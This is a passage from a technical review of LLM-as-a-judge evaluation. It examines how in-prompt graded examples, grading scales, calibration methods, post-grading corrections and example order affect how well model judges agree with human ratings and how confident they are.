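| GPT-4.1 | 0 | -0.140 | 0.053 | 0.193 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 0.176 | -0.012 | 0.144 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | -0.043 | 0.025 | 0.211 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4 | 0.231 | 0.010 | 0.140 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8 | 0.296 | 0.057 | 0.142 |

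The error is the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight than the mean absolute error does. The four-example figures are averages over three sets of examples.

With four examples, all three models improved overall, but none became reliably better at ordering questions of the same level. GPT-5.5's overall correlation doubled, while its correlation within levels fell from 0.103 to 0.038. Between 98% and 100% of the predictions made with four examples fell between 0.2 and 0.6. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models mainly learned the range of the scale and the typical value for each level from the examples.

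The lower errors also look less impressive next to a simple baseline. Always answering with the average of the true values would give an error equal to their standard deviation, 0.133, which is lower than any error in the table. Using each level's own average would reduce the error to about 0.125. Neither baseline needs a language model, but both require more graded questions than the prompts contained and can't distinguish between two questions at the same level.

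A judge of summaries could likewise learn which sources usually score well if the examples in its prompt came from the same source or system as the text it was grading. This would raise its overall correlation with human scores. A researcher would need to compute the correlation separately for each source to find out whether the judge had also become better at grading individual summaries.

### Low ratings that examples did not restore

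Showing a judge some examples with low scores seems an obvious remedy if it never gives low scores itself. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Jury Duty* with six multimodal judges, which take images as well as text. With no reference answer, the judges rated images from 1 to 5 in answer to questions that people from different cultures might answer differently. For instance, many Americans associate convenience-store food with low quality, while many people in mainland China see it as a fresh and reliable meal. Five American and five Chinese annotators rated the same 626 images.

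Zero-shot, the judges rarely used the bottom of the scale. Lee and colleagues then added five rated images to the prompt, one for each point on the scale, so two in five examples had a low rating. They tried examples with American or Chinese ratings and with American or Chinese subjects, which made four versions. These are the results for the images with Chinese subjects:

| Measure | No examples | Five examples |
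|---|---|---|
| Ratings of 1 or 2 | 12.7% | 10.9% to 12.7% |
| Ratings of 5 | | 4 to 7 points higher |
| Ratings of 1 or 2 where Americans gave low ratings | 16.5% | 14.2% to 16.6% |

With examples in the prompt, the judges gave more 5s but no more low ratings. They can't have been copying the mix of grades, because only one example in five had a 5. They didn't pick up the annotators' standards either. Switching between American and Chinese ratings in the examples moved the result by at most 0.04 on a scale from -1 (the Chinese average) to +1 (the American average). With any of the four sets of examples, the judges moved slightly closer to the Chinese annotators and away from the American ones by about the same amount.

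A low rating from an American annotator isn't the correct answer for everyone, so the judges' high ratings weren't simply mistakes. Still, the experiment shows that a judge may not use the whole scale even when the examples cover it. Direct instructions seem to have worked a little better. On images that Americans rated low, the judges gave low ratings 10% to 24% of the time, depending on the model, and 22% to 27% with the most effective prompt telling them to answer as an American. One image per rating may be too little to show why an annotator disliked something, whereas a model may already have a good deal of information about American tastes.

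### Strict graders and student mathematics

Examples can also fail when they come from the same problem the judge is grading. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 224 solutions by high-school students to 14 mathematics problems, and on 224 solutions written by language models. The judge always saw a reference solution with a marking scheme, so this wasn't reference-free grading. In one experiment, the judge also saw two graded student solutions to the same problem, one with a high score and one with a low score.

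| Judge | Solutions by | Exact match, no examples | Exact match, two examples | Off by 2 or more points, no examples | Off by 2 or more points, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | Students | 37.9% | 39.3% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | Models | 57.8% | 58.5% | 17.4% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Students | 37.7% | 38.3% | 28.7% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Models | 67.6% | 58.5% | 12.8% | 17.9% |

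The scoring excludes the solutions used as examples, so the two conditions don't cover exactly the same items. Even so, the examples clearly made little difference to how well the judges graded student solutions. For Gemini, the gap in exact match between student and model solutions narrowed from 30 to 20 points, but almost entirely because it graded the model solutions less accurately.

Human disagreement doesn't explain the poor results. When a second person graded 50 of the student solutions, 82% of the scores matched exactly and none differed by two points or more.

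Mao and colleagues examined the 64 student solutions on which Gemini was off by at least two points. The most common problem, in 26 cases, was misjudging how heavily to penalise an error. One student made an algebra mistake at the start of a trigonometry problem and carried it through the rest. The expert gave 2 points out of 14 and Gemini gave 11. Gemini's explanation correctly identified the mistake, but it still gave credit for later steps that would have been reasonable if the first one had been right.

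Examples seem like they should teach this kind of strictness, but one good and one bad solution may not contain the same type of mistake as the next student's work. A low total also doesn't show how many points the grader took off for each error. The marking scheme already described the scale in detail, so the two examples may have added little about it, and they were too few to cover the ways a solution can go wrong.

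### How the scale itself affects the scores

Changing the scale can alter a judge's scores by as much as adding examples, so a fair test of examples has to keep the scale fixed. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that 12 graduate students and six language models gave the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks, including SummEval and MT-Bench. All raters could use fractions on every scale, so the wider scales didn't allow finer distinctions.

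Li and colleagues compared the models' average score for each item with the students' average, using the intraclass correlation coefficient, which falls when two sets of scores differ in level as well as when they differ in order. Agreement was highest on the 0 to 5 scale and lowest on the 0 to 10 scale, with 0 to 100 in between, so shorter scales weren't always better. The 0 to 5 scale also wasn't the best on every benchmark, and MT-Bench was one exception. With only 25 items from each benchmark, the study is too small to settle which scale suits which task.

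After conversion to a common range, each model's scores on the three scales mostly matched for toxicity and for similarity in meaning between two sentences. They matched much less well for the open-ended tasks in SummEval and MT-Bench, especially with weaker models. A 4 out of 5 and an 8 out of 10 from the same judge may therefore represent different levels of quality, which makes it risky to compare studies that used different scales.

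Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a scale that judges seemed to misunderstand. They had ten models rate sentences for toxicity and sentiment without a reference, and compared the results with average ratings from 15 and 10 people, respectively. On a scale from -3 to 3, the judges' toxicity ratings averaged 0.31 points too high after conversion to a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers attribute this to the zero in the middle, which suggests "neutral". A harmless sentence should get -3, but a judge that takes 0 to mean "not toxic" rates it 0.

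Finer scales seemed to reduce error in the same study. The mean absolute error was 0.44 points for scales of 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, and 0.55 for the two scales with seven whole numbers. Part of this difference arises because the human averages included fractions, and a whole number can't match an average of 4.4. The raters in the study by Li and colleagues could use fractions throughout, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict.

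The choice of scale can change which model looks best. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three for sentiment on the seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on the 0 to 100 scale.

### Longer prompts and stricter verdicts

Examples can do more good when the scale is confusing. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's three prompts added instructions and examples together, and the longest also described every point on the scale. Bias in the next table is the size of each judge's mean signed error, ignoring its direction, averaged over the judges:

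| Measure, in points on a scale from 1 to 7 | Shortest prompt | Middle prompt | Longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity bias, all scales | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Toxicity bias, without the -3 to 3 scale | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Toxicity mean absolute error, all scales | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Sentiment bias, all scales | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The longest prompt reduced toxicity bias by 0.09 points, but by only 0.03 excluding the -3 to 3 scale. Most of the reduction therefore came from helping judges use that scale, which was avoidable. On the other scales, the middle prompt did as well as the longest one. Sentiment bias was small to begin with and hardly changed.

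The absolute error follows a different pattern, falling mostly between the middle and longest prompts. The longest prompt therefore seems to have improved the ratings of individual sentences as well as the average rating. This might be due to the extra examples, or to the descriptions of each score or the reasoning procedure that the longest prompt also contained.

The longer prompts also made judges stricter in a separate pass/fail test. The judges checked a model's answers to 600 difficult questions against verified answers. Leniency, the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer, fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest, while accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 96.0%.

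That fall is easy to misread as a large drop in wrongly accepted answers. Each prompt produced 12,000 verdicts, and the published percentages imply roughly these numbers of errors:

| Error | Shortest prompt | Middle prompt | Longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong answer | 330 | 283 | 249 |
| Rejected a correct answer | 76 | 103 | 226 |

With the longest prompt, the judges accepted 81 fewer wrong answers but rejected 150 more correct ones. They could have become stricter even without examples, because the prompt included an instruction that one critical error makes a whole response false, even if the final answer looks plausible. The labels treated as correct also came partly from the judges' own majority verdicts, so small differences in accuracy are less certain.

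### Correcting the scores after grading

Human grades can also improve a judge's results without going into the prompt. If the judge gives pass/fail verdicts, evaluators can compare them with human grades to measure the share of good texts it accepts (its sensitivity) and the share of bad texts it rejects (its specificity). They can then use these two rates to correct the overall pass rate.

The judge's observed pass rate combines good texts that it accepts with bad texts that it wrongly accepts:

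$$\text{observed rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and accepts 66% of a system's answers. The estimated true rate of good answers is (0.66 + 0.7 - 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 - 1) = 0.36 / 0.6, or 60%. As a check, 60 good answers in 100 would produce 54 passes and the 40 bad ones would produce 12, for a total of 66.

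The correction works poorly when the judge is weak. If a judge accepts good and bad texts equally often, its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, and the formula divides by zero. The correction can also give impossible estimates. The judge in the example should accept about 30% of answers even if they are all bad, so an observed acceptance rate of 25% would give an estimated true rate of -8%. This may happen by chance in a small sample, or because the judge is stricter with the new answers than with the ones people graded.

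Errors in the measured sensitivity and specificity also carry over to the estimate. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 answers, and its sensitivity and specificity come from 120 good and 80 bad texts that people have graded. The 95% margin of error is then about 10 percentage points. If those 200 texts were a random sample of the same 1,000 answers, it would be better to count the human passes directly, which has a margin of about 7 points. The formula is more useful for reusing earlier human grades to evaluate new systems. The judge must then have the same error rates on the new systems' texts, which it may not if those texts are harder to grade or written in a different style.

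Ratings can be corrected in a similar way by matching the judge's mean and standard deviation to those of the human grades:

$$\text{corrected score} = \bar h + \frac{s_h}{s_j}\,(j - \bar j)$$

Here j is the judge's score, the bars mark averages, and s_h and s_j are the standard deviations of the human and judge scores. For the earlier hypothetical judge that scored every text one point too high, the formula subtracts one point from each score. The formula can't change the order of the texts or separate two that the judge scored the same.

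Demonstrations could do both of those things, so they have more potential than a correction after grading, but they are less predictable. In the study by Chen and colleagues, they mainly taught the models the typical values, which a calculation could have supplied more reliably. In *Jury Duty*, they didn't even correct the level. A correction uses all the available human grades, while a prompt usually contains only a handful.

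Averaging several judges can also reduce bias without human grades. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that groups of three different models, whose prompts and scales could also differ, had 37% less bias for sentiment and 35% less for toxicity than a single judge. This works when some judges score too high and others too low, but if they all score too high, the average will also be too high.

Researchers can combine demonstrations and corrections, as long as they use different texts for each. Someone with 200 human grades could put five in the prompt and use the other 195 to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity with those examples in place. Using the same five for both would make the judge look better than it is, because their grades are already in the prompt. If the examples change, both rates need to be measured again, since new examples may make the judge stricter or more lenient.

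## How demonstrations change the judge's confidence

A judge with the right overall pass rate can still be wrong about many individual texts. If its confidence shows which verdicts are doubtful, people can check those and accept the rest. In the experiments on reference-free judges below, adding examples to the prompt often made this confidence more useful, but each experiment used a fixed number of examples, usually five. The studies that compared different numbers of examples tested classification and question answering, so they don't show how a judge's confidence changes as examples are added.

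### Where the confidence figure comes from

Suppose a judge has to pick the better of two summaries, A and B. There are several ways to get a confidence figure for its choice:

- The token probability. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.9 just before writing its verdict, its confidence in A is 90%. This takes only one run, but the figure can miss human disagreement, because a model can be almost certain of its next word on a question that divides people.
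- A stated percentage. The prompt asks the judge how sure it is, which works even if the service doesn't return token probabilities. The answer is more generated text, though, and may have little to do with how often the judge is right.
- The share of repeated runs that agree. If four runs out of five choose A, the confidence is 80%. This costs more, and it can't reveal a mistake that every run makes.

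*Calibrating LLM Judges (2025)* instead uses linear probes, simple models that estimate uncertainty from the judge model's internal activity and therefore require access to it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't measure whether confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, so some studies also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence doesn't separate them at all, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

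In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) tested the first two methods on judges that compared pairs of chatbot answers or summaries without a reference answer. GPT-4 Turbo matched the human majority on 72% to 76% of pairs, but it was overconfident, with an ECE of about 0.2 under either method. Its stated percentages had an AUROC of only 0.55, so they were almost useless for finding its mistakes.

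Some newer models state their confidence well, at least on multiple-choice questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, using a score that rewards both accuracy and calibration. Two models scored higher than the human tester, but several scored lower than a calibrated baseline that guesses at random. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated.

### How calibration changed with more examples in 2023

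In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that models' confidence became less accurate and then more accurate as examples were added to the prompt. They tested LLaMA models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, and fine-tuned versions of them, on text classification and reasoning questions. They used zero, one, two, three, four or eight randomly chosen examples and measured confidence from token probabilities. None of the tasks involved judging generated text, and the models are now old.

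These are some of the ECE results for the 30-billion-parameter model:

| Task | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Accuracy, 0 to 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.139 | 0.112 | 0.080 | 61% to 96% |
| Science questions (OpenBook QA) | 0.036 | 0.231 | 0.255 | 0.206 | 0.191 | 39% to 66% |
| Everyday reasoning (Commonsense QA) | 0.048 | 0.232 | 0.290 | 0.283 | 0.289 | 36% to 65% |
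| News topics (AGNews) | 0.261 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.047 | 37% to 86% |

Sentiment fits the reported pattern well, but results on the other tasks vary widely. Calibration on everyday reasoning got worse and stayed worse, while a single example nearly eliminated the calibration error on news topics. One example raised expected calibration error (ECE) on six of the eight tasks reported for this model, and sentiment was the only one of those six where ECE returned to its zero-shot level.

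A model can have a low zero-shot expected calibration error (ECE) and still be inaccurate. On everyday reasoning, the model got only 36% of the five-option questions right, and its confidence was about as low. Adding one example to the prompt raised accuracy to 59%, but probably raised confidence even more.

The examples also had to be different. The 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.064 on sentiment with eight different examples. Repeating one example instead raised ECE to 0.111 and lowered accuracy from 95% to 82%, so prompt length alone doesn't explain why more examples eventually helped.

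### Simulated Annotators

Jung and colleagues used demonstrations to estimate how much people would disagree. If five people split three to two over a pair of summaries, a judge shouldn't be very confident about which one people prefer. Their method, Simulated Annotators, tries to reproduce this disagreement with a single model:

1. Collect K graded pairs from each of N human annotators.
2. Write a separate prompt for each annotator, containing that person's K examples and an instruction to predict the same person's verdict on a new pair.
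3. Run the judge once with each prompt and record the probability of each verdict.
4. Average the probabilities. The verdict with the highest average becomes the judge's choice, and that average becomes its confidence.

As a formula, the confidence for a new pair x is

$$c(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, E_j)$$

where y is a possible verdict and E_j is the set of K examples from annotator j. The paper describes this as an agreement ratio between the simulated annotators, but the formula averages probabilities instead of counting votes. If five runs give A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.20, the confidence in A is 70%, although four of the five runs prefer it.

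Jung and colleagues used five annotators with five examples each. They also tried replacing each person's labels with the majority's choice or with a coin flip. The results for GPT-4 Turbo were:

| Source of confidence | ECE, chatbot answers | AUROC, chatbot answers | ECE, summaries | AUROC, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, no examples | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| Five prompts, coin-flip labels | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
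| Five prompts, majority labels | 0.106 | 0.718 | 0.062 | 0.755 |
| Five prompts, individual labels | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

Weaker judges improved even more. On chatbot answers, Mistral 7B's ECE fell from 0.374 to 0.075, and its agreement with the human majority rose from 62% to 68%.

Most of GPT-4 Turbo's improvement in calibration didn't depend on real human preferences. Examples with coin-flip labels produced 85% of the drop in ECE on chatbot answers and 75% on summaries. This may be because averaging across runs lowers confidence whenever a verdict changes with the examples in the prompt. Random labels might also make the model less certain because they follow no pattern. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it added examples and increased the number of runs together. It also didn't vary the number of examples per prompt.

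Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, provide a partial comparison. They tested newer judges with no examples, with the preferences of one randomly chosen annotator, and with five simulated annotators. These are the AUROC results for Llama 3 70B:

| Dataset | No examples | One annotator | Five annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0.599 | 0.614 | 0.616 |
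| HH-RLHF | 0.551 | 0.637 | 0.654 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.746 | 0.734 | 0.735 |
| TL;DR | 0.585 | 0.612 | 0.605 |

Using five annotators instead of one made little difference. Adding any examples helped much more on HH-RLHF, where people judged responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, perhaps because the examples showed how those people weighed the two. On Chatbot Arena, examples made the judge slightly worse at identifying its own mistakes.

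Jin and colleagues got better results by training a small network to estimate confidence from the judge's probabilities under many different sets of examples. For Llama 3 70B, this raised AUROC to between 0.68 and 0.79. But the method requires 155 runs per new pair when it uses five annotators and every possible subset of one to five examples from each. It also used about 3,000 training examples for each dataset, compared with 25 in the original method.

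### Sending uncertain items to a stronger judge

In selective grading, a judge's verdict counts only if its confidence reaches a threshold, λ. Other items go to a stronger judge or remain ungraded. Jung and colleagues choose λ so that, with probability at least 1 - δ,

$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Here α is the highest disagreement rate the user will accept, and δ is the accepted risk that the procedure picks a threshold with a disagreement rate above α.

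Choosing the threshold requires a calibration set of new items that people have graded. The procedure starts with a very high threshold and computes an upper limit for the judge's true disagreement rate on the items above it. It then lowers the threshold step by step until that limit exceeds α.

Suppose α is 15% and δ is 10%. If 200 calibration items lie above a threshold and the judge gets 20 wrong, the observed error rate is 10% and the upper limit is about 13%, so the threshold is acceptable. If only 40 items lie above it and the judge gets 4 wrong, the observed rate is still 10%, but the upper limit is about 19%, so the sample is too small to support the guarantee.

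Jung and colleagues started with Mistral 7B, passed uncertain pairs to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4 Turbo, and left a pair ungraded if all three were uncertain. Each judge had its own threshold, chosen using the calibration items that the earlier judges had passed on. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of each dataset:

| Dataset | Annotators × examples each | Target agreement | Coverage (pairs graded) | Splits that met the target |
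|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 5 × 5 | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 5 × 5 | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J | 3 × 3 | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

Guaranteeing higher agreement means grading fewer pairs. When GPT-4 graded all the Chatbot Arena pairs, it agreed with people on about 78% of them. The three judges together could guarantee 80% agreement while grading 79% of the pairs, but raising the target to 90% reduced that share to 48%.

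Accepting every GPT-4 verdict with at least 85% confidence covered 95% of the Chatbot Arena pairs, but agreement reached the 85% target in only 0.1% of the splits.

Adding simulated annotators raised coverage only slightly. At the 85% target, one annotator with five examples covered 60.9% of the pairs, and five annotators covered 63.2%. The cost rose from 0.66 to 2.85 times that of running GPT-4 once on every pair, so someone who mainly wants to save money would do better with one annotator.

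People agreed with each other less on the ungraded pairs than on the graded ones, with an average majority of 82% against 90%. This suggests that the method identified some contested cases, but comparing two systems only on the graded pairs could hide differences on harder ones.

Selective grading also works with recent models and no demonstrations. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns label probabilities without any text, and sent its uncertain verdicts to GPT-6. GPT-6 graded 31% of the 1,610 pairs. The combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. On two new sets of harder pairs, the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy but sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6, which saved only a quarter of the cost.

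The same study found that on free prose without a reference, every LLM judge tested had close to chance accuracy but was still confident. Sending uncertain items to a stronger judge can't fix this, because many wrong verdicts aren't flagged as uncertain and the stronger judge is no better.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee assumes that the calibration items and the new items come from the same distribution. To test a case where they don't, Jung and colleagues calibrated on responses from one group of models and graded responses from another. Agreement still met the 85% target in 91% of the splits, although coverage fell from 63% to 55%. But all the pairs came from Chatbot Arena, so the test doesn't cover a change of task or of human graders. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that several earlier studies of judge confidence hadn't tested whether a correction fitted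 on one task works on another.

The guarantee also covers agreement with the people who graded the calibration set, not correctness. A judge could meet the target for one group of graders and miss it for another, as the difference between expert and crowdworker ratings on SummEval suggests.

Jung and colleagues also assume that disagreement mostly falls as confidence rises, but Jin and colleagues found that this isn't always true. They retested Simulated Annotators with newer open models, an 85% target and a δ of 10%, so at least 90% of the splits should have met the target. With Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-OSS-120B as the three judges, about 90% did on AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, but only 74% on TL;DR and 47% on HH-RLHF.

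Jin and colleagues attribute such failures to unreliable confidence, but that may not fully explain them. The procedure stops at the first threshold that fails, so confidence that ranks the pairs poorly should mainly make it stop early and grade fewer of them. Chance differences between calibration and test items could explain a modest shortfall, but hardly a drop to 47%.

The judge's confidence becomes less reliable when it has more texts to choose from. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used five simulated annotators with five examples each and compared agreement at different confidence thresholds. For Qwen2.5 72B on TL;DR, a higher threshold gave lower agreement in 14% of the comparisons with five candidate summaries and in 34% with twenty. A random ordering would give about 50%. The problem was largely solved when the judge first narrowed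 the candidates to a shortlist.

### Using the demonstrations to check the model

The graded examples in a prompt can be used to test whether the model's confidence is reliable. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) does this with a method called CalibFormer. As the model reads the prompt, it predicts each example's label from the examples before it, and CalibFormer compares these predictions with the true labels. If the model was 95% confident on several examples but got half of them wrong, its 95% confidence on the new item deserves little trust.

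CalibFormer is a small neural network that turns this record into a corrected confidence figure. It uses the model's two highest label probabilities, whether the previous prediction was right, and how much probability the model had given to the previous true label. Dhar and colleagues trained it on three language models and ten classification tasks, then tested it on four other models and eight other tasks. They chose the examples either at random or by their similarity to the new item. Average ECE was:

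| Model | Random examples | Random, corrected | Similar examples | Similar, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.072 | 0.183 | 0.061 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.209 | 0.055 | 0.180 | 0.052 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.102 | 0.049 | 0.083 | 0.049 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (four tasks) | 0.122 | 0.045 | 0.102 | 0.040 |

Similar examples improved average calibration for every model before correction. For Phi-4-mini, they also raised accuracy from 59% to 70%, so its calibration may have improved partly because its accuracy moved closer to its high confidence.

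The number of examples mattered less. Accuracy usually rose as Dhar and colleagues added more, but uncorrected ECE improved only slightly on average, and on some tasks it became erratic or got worse. Averaged over the three open models, uncorrected ECE fell from 0.190 with three to ten examples to 0.181 with five to fifteen, and corrected ECE fell from 0.060 to 0.054. More examples improved the correction because they gave it a longer record of the model's mistakes.

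Temperature scaling provides much of this benefit without CalibFormer. It makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by the same factor, and it reduced Phi-4-mini's ECE from 0.257 to 0.091 when the researchers fitted it to the examples in each prompt. Zhang and colleagues found temperature scaling unsatisfactory in 2023, but they used older models and mostly fitted one correction for many prompts.

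Dhar and colleagues also tried averaging Phi-4-mini's predictions over five random orders of the same examples, which reduced ECE only to 0.214. They present this as the method from *Trust or Escalate*, but that method, Simulated Annotators, uses different examples in each prompt, so the comparison doesn't show which method works better.

A judge that gives pass/fail verdicts is a classifier, so CalibFormer could in principle correct the judge's confidence. The closest tasks in the study were detecting toxic comments and harmful prompts, which don't require judging how good an answer is. *Trust or Escalate* tested reference-free judges, but only in pairwise comparisons, and its conference submission leaves scores for single texts to future research. So neither study shows whether demonstrations would make a judge's confidence in a score of 4 out of 5 more reliable.

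## Which demonstrations are shown: labels, order and the luck of the draw

If a judge's agreement or confidence changes when examples are added to its prompt, the change may have a cause other than the number of examples. Going from one graded summary to four also changes the mix of high and low grades, the topics, the grade that comes last and the length of the prompt. Four examples can be split evenly between pass and fail, which is impossible with one.

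Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, provide figures that show how misleading a comparison of two counts can be. They drew five single examples and five sets of four for a system that answers questions about short videos. A Llama 3.1 8B judge then accepted or rejected each answer. On a collection of questions called NExT-QA, the judge accepted 55.1% of the answers without examples, and these shares with them:

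| Draw | One example | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2% | 57.9% |
| 2 | 58.7% | 57.4% |
| 3 | 58.4% | 82.2% |
| 4 | 53.1% | 55.2% |
| 5 | 63.6% | 53.6% |

Someone who saw only the first draw would conclude that more examples make the judge much stricter, which is the opposite of what the third draw suggests. The paper reports 25 examples in total, so the single examples were apparently not part of the sets of four, and each row compares different material. The examples also went into the prompt of the model that wrote the answers, so the answers could change along with the judge.

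### Three accepted answers out of four

To isolate the judge, Ahmad and colleagues took 200 answers from each of two datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. These answers stayed the same whichever examples were in the prompt. Two people marked every answer and agreed on about 85% of them, and another language model settled the rest. The resulting labels counted 56.5% of the NExT-QA answers and 63.5% of the MSVD-QA answers as acceptable.

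The judge saw four examples, of which one, two or three had an "accept" verdict. The kappas below follow from the published error counts:

| Dataset | Accepts among the four examples | Judge accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 0.36 |
| NExT-QA | 2 | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 0.17 |
| NExT-QA | 2 | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 0.30 |
| NExT-QA | 3 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 0.20 |
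| MSVD-QA | 1 | 64.0% | 31 | 30 | 0.34 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 | 61.5% | 35 | 39 | 0.21 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 | 66.0% | 32 | 27 | 0.35 |
| MSVD-QA | 3 | 83.0% | 52 | 13 | 0.21 |

When one or two of the examples in the prompt were labeled "accept", the judge's acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the human rate. With three, it was 29.5 points too high on NExT-QA and 19.5 points too high on MSVD-QA.

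Percent agreement would not have shown this. On NExT-QA, the judge made 73 errors with the accept-heavy set, and 69 and 82 with the two balanced sets. The accept-heavy set had mostly replaced wrong rejections with wrong acceptances. Balanced examples didn't make it a good judge either, since its kappa was never above 0.36. The two balanced sets also gave quite different kappas on both datasets.

The set with three rejections did not make the judge too strict. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that judges already tend to accept answers, so accept-heavy examples strengthen that tendency, while reject-heavy ones first have to overcome it. But with balanced examples, this judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did in three of four cases, which doesn't seem to fit that explanation. The researchers could have tested it using the judge's yes and no probabilities, but they did not record them.

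The judge in this experiment always had the true answer to compare with, so the results aren't direct evidence about reference-free grading. The experiment also used only one small judge, which gave only pass/fail verdicts.

A more serious problem is that only one set was accept-heavy, so anything else unusual about its four examples could have caused the jump. Two of them were about the timing of events and one was about causes, while the other sets had one about timing and two about causes. Ahmad and colleagues argue that question type can't explain a jump of 20 to 30 points, because the judge's acceptance rates for different types of question were only about 9 points apart. But that figure covers only the questions being graded, so it doesn't measure the effect of changing the types of question in the examples.

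The results with one example give only weak support. On NExT-QA, the judge accepted an average of 61.0% of answers across two draws with an accepted example and 55.9% across two draws with a rejected one, but one of the accepted examples gave a slightly lower rate than one of the rejected ones. Still, the jump with four examples is large and appears on both datasets. People who write judge prompts often pick good answers as illustrations, so the balance of accepted and rejected examples is worth checking, which takes little effort.

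### One draw and five draws

The gain from a single example on NExT-QA also depended on which example was drawn. Ahmad and colleagues report the judge's acceptance rate as the video system's accuracy, and this ranged over 18 points across the five draws. The best draw, 16.09 points above the result without examples, was the one used in their first pilot, so a study that stopped there would have reported a large improvement.

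The average gain over all five draws was 5.88 points, with a standard deviation of 6.81. The standard error is 6.81 / √5, or 3.05 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about -2.6 to 14.3. The gain is not statistically significant (p = 0.126), but the interval is wide enough to include a large effect. On MSVD-QA, the same examples lowered the average from 77.7% to 74.4%.

Picking the best of several draws makes the results even more misleading. If results follow a normal distribution, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With the spread seen here, selection alone would produce an apparent improvement of nearly 8 points.

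Using four examples instead of one made the results more stable only when the mix of verdicts was controlled. The four sets that were not accept-heavy gave NExT-QA results within about 4 points of each other, with a standard deviation of 2.0. This makes sense, since one odd example has less influence among four than by itself. Including the accept-heavy set raised the standard deviation to 11.8.

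### The same examples in a different order

Even with the same examples, their order can change the results. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, measured this by testing ten sets of examples in ten orders each. If $a_{ij}$ is the accuracy with set i in order j, their two measures are

$$\sigma_{\text{order}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \text{sd}_j(a_{ij}), \qquad \sigma_{\text{selection}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} \text{sd}_i(a_{ij})$$

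where M is the number of sets, P is the number of orders and sd is the standard deviation. The order measure keeps the set fixed and shuffles it. The selection measure swaps the set while keeping the same permutation.

Changing the order of the examples produced an average spread of 1.97 percentage points across the models and tasks, and changing which examples were selected produced 2.25. The selection figure probably overstates how much the content of the examples matters, because a new set also puts different texts at the start and end of the prompt. Most of the models were open, with up to 27 billion parameters, and the tasks were classification and problem solving, so these spreads may differ for models that grade text. GPT-5 nano, the only commercial model, was more sensitive to order (2.34 points) than to selection (1.98).

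A good order can be worth searching for. Li and colleagues tried up to 128 orders on a separate development set, and the best one did nearly as well on new items as the order that turned out to be best for those items. About 250 development items were enough. But the best order for one set of maths problems did no better than a random order on another, so copying an order from a different task is unlikely to help.

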